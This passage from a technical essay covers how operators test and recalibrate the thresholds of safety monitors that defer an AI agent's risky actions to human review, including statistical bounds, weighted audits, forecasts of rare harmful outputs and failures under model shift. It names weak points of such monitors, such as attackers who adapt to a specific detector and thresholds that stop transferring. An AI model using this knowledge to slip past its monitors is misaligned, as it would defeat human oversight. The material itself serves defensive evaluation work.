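To test the detection rate, the operator withholds whole families of attacks and their close relatives from training and tuning, freezes the threshold, and then applies it to each withheld family. A leak-free open-set evaluation follows the same order.

Suppose the operator tests K families in this way and a new one then appears. If the new family is exchangeable with the others, its detection rate is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all K + 1 rates. The probability that it is lower than all the others is therefore at most

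1/(K + 1),

with ties only reducing it. Twelve families give a bound of 7.7%. Getting down to 5% takes 19 families, and 1% takes 99.

The bound does not limit how much worse the new family may be. If the lowest of 12 detection rates is 60%, the next family has at most a 7.7% chance of falling below 60%, but if it does, its rate could be zero.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of argument to build prediction sets for a new environment from data on several earlier ones. The argument can also set a threshold. For each known family, the operator finds the highest threshold that still catches 90% of the cases, then adopts the lowest of these thresholds. With 19 families, the adopted threshold has at least a 95% chance of catching 90% of the cases in a new family, provided the new family is exchangeable with the others.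 However, a single family that resembles ordinary traffic can push the threshold so low that the system defers on almost everything.

Counting families is partly a matter of judgement. The 12 families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested include three versions of one persuasion attack, each with prompts written by a different language model. Counting these as one leaves 10 families and raises the bound to 9.1%.

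Results from tested attack families do not carry over to an attacker who adapts. Suppose the attacker tries 20 new families, all exchangeable with the 12 that the operator tested. Each of the 32 is equally likely to be the hardest to detect, so there is a 62.5% chance that the attacker has found a family harder to detect than any the operator tested. If the attacker designs an attack around this particular detector, the attack does not come from the same population as the tested families, and no number of tested families gives a bound.

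### When misses are rare

Within a family, the number of tests limits how low a miss rate the operator can establish. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. For m = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so catching all 299 stand-ins was enough to put the miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the system misses one, the operator needs 473 tests in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 tests without a miss.

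The conclusion applies only to the population the tests came from. Testing 299 rewordings of one request is closer to running one test than 299. If the operator divides 300 tests equally among 12 families and sees no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate for any single family is still about 11%.

Live traffic is the right population, but it contains too few dangerous cases. Suppose people audit 1,000 random actions that the example system did not defer. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, they will find no dangerous actions about 90% of the time, even if the system misses every one. They would need to audit about 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one, or about 60,000 if the system missed only half the dangerous actions.

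A weighted audit concentrates on the actions most likely to be misses. Of the roughly 9,900 actions a day that the system lets through, the operator might audit one in 10 of the 900 with the highest scores and one in 900 of the other 9,000, or about 100 a day in total. Each miss found in the high-scoring group counts as 10, and each miss found in the other group counts as 900, which keeps the estimate of total misses unbiased.

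If most misses score just below the threshold, this audit finds them about ten times as often as a random audit of the same size. If most have low scores, it finds them about a ninth as often, and finding a single one raises the estimate by 900. The audit's advantage therefore depends on an assumption about how the misses score.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for how likely the original model was to write it. This lets them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They have to assume that an automatic judge recognises harm and that the altered model can produce every answer the original can.

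Results from Angell and colleagues also show that one attempt per request is a weak test. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

The operator can also get more dangerous examples by planting prepared ones in live traffic, in a form that can do no damage, and counting how many the system stops. Ten a day would produce 299 within a month. This tests the whole system, including the reviewers, but it assumes that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. Planting can also make reviewers more alert, because with ten planted cases a day, up to about one in ten escalated actions is dangerous, compared with the usual one in 100 or so.

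### Forecasting from near misses

The operator can also extrapolate from behaviour that has not yet appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse every request in a small test while some requests still have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The method works as follows:

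1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to −log(−log p).
3. Plot these values against the logarithm of the number of queries one would expect to need to see a probability that high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose we expect the highest probability of the behaviour to be 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line in these units means that it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries. Among 100,000 queries, the forecast highest probability is about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing would then probably occur within a few dozen attempts at the worst query.

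Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query came that close, and 34% were too low. An operator could use the same method on a system with a filter by counting only the harmful answers that the filter lets through.

The forecast assumes that the top ten queries already show how the tail behaves and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change a query's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the second assumption may fail even without an attacker.

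### When the model changes

A model can change without anyone retraining it. Operators often store its weights less precisely to save memory (quantization). They may also change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested whether conformal guarantees still hold after such changes. The tests covered eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, four sets of questions, and 12 combinations of three precisions and four temperatures.

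The prediction set was meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The table gives averages over the eight models when they ran with four-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The mismatched columns cover the 11 cases in which calibration used a different combination of weight precision and temperature.

| Questions | Same settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
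| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Temperature alone can do this. Suppose a model prefers a wrong option to the right one, and at a temperature of 2 assigns them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 98% and 2%. A cut-off that admits any option with at least 10% keeps the right answer in the first case but drops it in the second, where a robot that asks for help only when several options remain would go ahead with the wrong one.

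The effect varied so much between models and datasets that Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted it. They conclude that temperature and precision can each cause a failure when the other is fixed. Their averages support this less strongly than they appear to, because they fixed one setting in deployment but let both vary in calibration. The audit also left the models' training unchanged, and a new version of a model could change the scores much more.

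Their simplest remedy is to calibrate under each combination and use the largest of the 12 thresholds. A larger threshold admits more options to the prediction set, so this restored the 90% target in nearly every case but made the sets larger. For a deferral score, by contrast, the largest threshold keeps false alarms within budget under every combination but lets through more dangerous cases than the smaller thresholds do. To protect the detection rate, an operator has to use the smallest threshold and accept more reviews.

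### Two transfer tests with opposite results

A threshold can also transfer in one respect but not another. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with six. The system answered only when the model's stated confidence was at least 0.71.

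| | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if every valid answer counts | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Error rate among answers above the threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer rate at the threshold | 63.7% | 53.7% |

The selective risk transferred but the answer rate did not. This is the safer way to fail, though it would increase the reviewers' work by more than a quarter. The evidence on risk is limited because the two error rates come from 18 mistakes in 191 answers and 15 in 161, so the test could have missed a real increase of several percentage points.

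Removing two-thirds of the frames lowered the model's confidence by only 3.3%. Ortiz considers this a failure, which seems too harsh because the error rate without a threshold rose by less than four points. Many questions did not need the missing frames, so there was no reason for confidence to fall in proportion to the number removed. A better criticism is that confidence derived from the model's token probabilities rose slightly while accuracy fell.

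Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, got a much worse result with a small neural network that classifies network traffic and abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Santillana trained it on two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, leaving out one family of attacks each time, and measured how often it abstained on attacks from the missing family.

| Confidence required | Abstained, UNSW-NB15 | Abstained, CIC-IDS2017 |
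|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 17.8% |

An operator could choose a workable threshold on UNSW-NB15, but none of the thresholds from 5% to 99% worked on CIC-IDS2017, because the network assigned nearly 100% confidence to its wrong answers. Its median confidence was at least 99.9% for five of the seven missing families, and it mostly labelled the attacks as normal traffic. The averages give every family equal weight, although one CIC-IDS2017 family had only one test example and another had only five.

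A separate output that scores how likely an event is to be an attack did better, separating all nine missing UNSW-NB15 families from normal traffic with an AUROC of at least 85%. For port scans on CIC-IDS2017, however, its AUROC was 42.6%, worse than guessing. A port scan consists of many connections that each look ordinary, so a score based on one connection at a time lacks the information needed to detect it.

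Ortiz's video study kept the questions and removed some of the evidence. Higher confidence still went with fewer errors, so the old threshold remained useful. Santillana instead removed whole classes from training and compared separately trained networks. On CIC-IDS2017, confidence no longer distinguished known traffic from unknown attacks, and moving the threshold could not restore that.

### Updating the threshold from human feedback

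Once a system is running, its reviewers begin to supply the examples that were missing when the operator set the threshold. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses them to adjust the threshold for a fixed score. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, extend the method to update the score as well. Their "false positive rate" is the miss rate in the terms used here. Each input goes through these steps:

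1. If the score is above the threshold, a person labels the input.
2. If not, a person labels it with a small probability p. Any unseen case found this way counts 1/p times, to stand for similar ones that nobody checked.
3. The system estimates the miss rate for every candidate threshold and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It adopts the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the chosen limit, such as 5%.

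This gives a limit on the miss rate as long as the unseen cases keep coming from the same distribution. When new kinds of cases appear, Yamada and colleagues expect the miss rate to exceed the limit until the system has adapted.

The method needs many unseen cases. It starts by sending everything to a person and reduces that workload only when the margin is small enough. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula in the paper's theorem requires about 33,000 confirmed unseen cases, even if the estimated miss rate is zero. The example agent meets about one a day, so people would have to review every action for about 90 years. The method suits a hospital that regularly receives scans of unfamiliar conditions much better than an agent whose dangerous actions are rare.

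Feedback can improve the score long before there is enough of it to certify a miss rate. Santillana retrained the network with examples of the missing families. On UNSW-NB15, this raised average abstention at the 50% threshold from 37.5% to 87.9%. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, but the average AUROC of the attack score rose from 78.3% to 96.9%. Because the network had now seen these families, the gains do not predict how it would handle the next unseen family.

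### Recalibrating after a failed test

A few rules keep recalibration from hiding the problem that made it necessary:

- *Keep the logged inputs, not only their scores.* After an update, the operator can score the same inputs again and take the new tenth-highest value. This works for a filter on users' requests. An updated agent may propose different actions, so it has to run under supervision until it has produced a new log.
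- *Find out why false alarms increased before raising the threshold.* New users and a new attack can both raise scores. People should check a sample of the new high-scoring actions and add only confirmed ordinary ones to the log.
- *Measure detection again after every change.* Suppose ordinary scores rise by half a standard deviation, so that a threshold of 2.33 now gives 3.4% false alarms. Raising it to 2.83 restores the 1% budget, but detection of dangerous actions centred on 4 falls from 95% to 88%.
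- *Use new data for the next test.* A family that led the operator to change the system now counts as tuning data.

The operator may be able to reuse old labels if only the form of the inputs has changed. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) covers cases such as a new sensor, where labelled data exist only for the old one. The method transfers the calibration using unlabelled pairs of observations, one from each sensor, then corrects for remaining differences using unlabelled inputs from the new sensor. Its guarantee weakens as the measured mismatch grows.

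What to do in the meantime depends on which test failed:

| Failed test | Immediate response | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms on new traffic | Keep the threshold and add reviewers or a second automatic check | Collect a new log and set a new threshold |
| Poor detection of a withheld family | Require approval for the actions that such an attack would use | Improve the score or give it more context, then test on other families |
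| Either rate changes after a model update | Return to the previous model or settings | Recalibrate under the new settings and repeat both tests |

Sometimes no threshold will both stay within the review budget and reach the required detection rate, and the operator then has to limit what the system can do alone. For example, an agent that cannot reliably recognise a dangerous deletion can still edit files and draft messages, but a person must approve each deletion or the deleted data must first go to a recoverable archive.
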